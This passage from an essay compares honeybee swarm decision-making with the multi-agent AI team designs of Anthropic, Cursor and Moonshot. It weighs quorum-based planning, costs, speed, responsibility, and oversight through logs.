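### What the designs share with a swarm

| | Honeybee swarm | Anthropic | Cursor | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
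| Independent first looks | Scouts inspect the same site separately | Workers research separate parts | Workers build separate parts, but several reviewers check the same work | Workers do separate parts |
| Threshold for commitment | A quorum at one site | The lead agent judges that it has enough | Planners decide | The orchestrator decides |
| A way to object | Stop signals | Workers' reports | Reports, flags and explained changes | Workers' results |
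| Leader limited to execution | Yes | No | No | No |

Bees share the choice, and a few guide the rest. These AI teams do nearly the opposite, with a planner or lead agent making the main choices and many workers carrying them out. The workers work separately, but they usually answer different questions, so one worker's answer can't be used to check another's. Cursor's reviewers come closest to scout bees, since several of them judge the same thing.

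The developers' accounts describe what each agent does, but none reports a separate test of any of these four features. Any claim that a quorum or an independent first look would improve these teams is an inference from the bees and from the studies of voting and shared errors. Adding links between workers isn't enough, since the hybrid teams that Kim and colleagues tested did slightly worse on average than a single agent.

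The initial plan is the most promising place to try a shared choice, because a mistake there affects all later work. Lin notes that a large project needs the strongest models at only a few moments, such as when dividing up the work and making the main design decisions. Several planners could draft plans separately, preferably using models that make different mistakes. The team would adopt a plan only if enough reviewers supported it, and one planner would then carry it out.

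This need not cost much. In Cursor's least expensive run, the workers cost $411 and the planning about $928. If three planners had each done all the planning at that price, the run would have cost about $3,200, less than a third as much as the most expensive run. It would cost far less if the planners shared only the main decisions.

### Speed and responsibility

Sharing a decision can be slow. One swarm that Seeley, Visscher and Passino observed needed about 16 hours of dancing, spread over three days, to decide. Central control can also be slow, as Cursor found when all its agents' work had to pass through one integrator. Agents had to wait their turn for both the integrator and the shared file, whereas agents can vote in parallel without waiting.

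Requiring a quorum also doesn't guarantee a decision, because votes may split among several options. The developer should set a deadline and say in advance what happens if no option has enough support by then. For a minor choice that is easy to reverse, such as a file name, one agent can decide alone.

The worry about responsibility has better support, since none of Cursor's equal agents took on the hard problems. But a team can vote on a plan and still make one agent responsible for completing it, even if that agent voted for another. Central planning doesn't guarantee clear responsibility either. Cursor's main planner had no information about which agents picked up its tasks, or whether any did.

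People usually supervise agents more closely than they do in these swarms. The Decoder cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in production took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. In longer runs, a log has to provide some of that oversight. For the leasing decision, the log would show which workers chose the firm, what quorum the company had set and which agent prepared the contract. If the lease turned out badly, the company could see whether the workers had picked the wrong firm or the orchestrator had entered the wrong terms.
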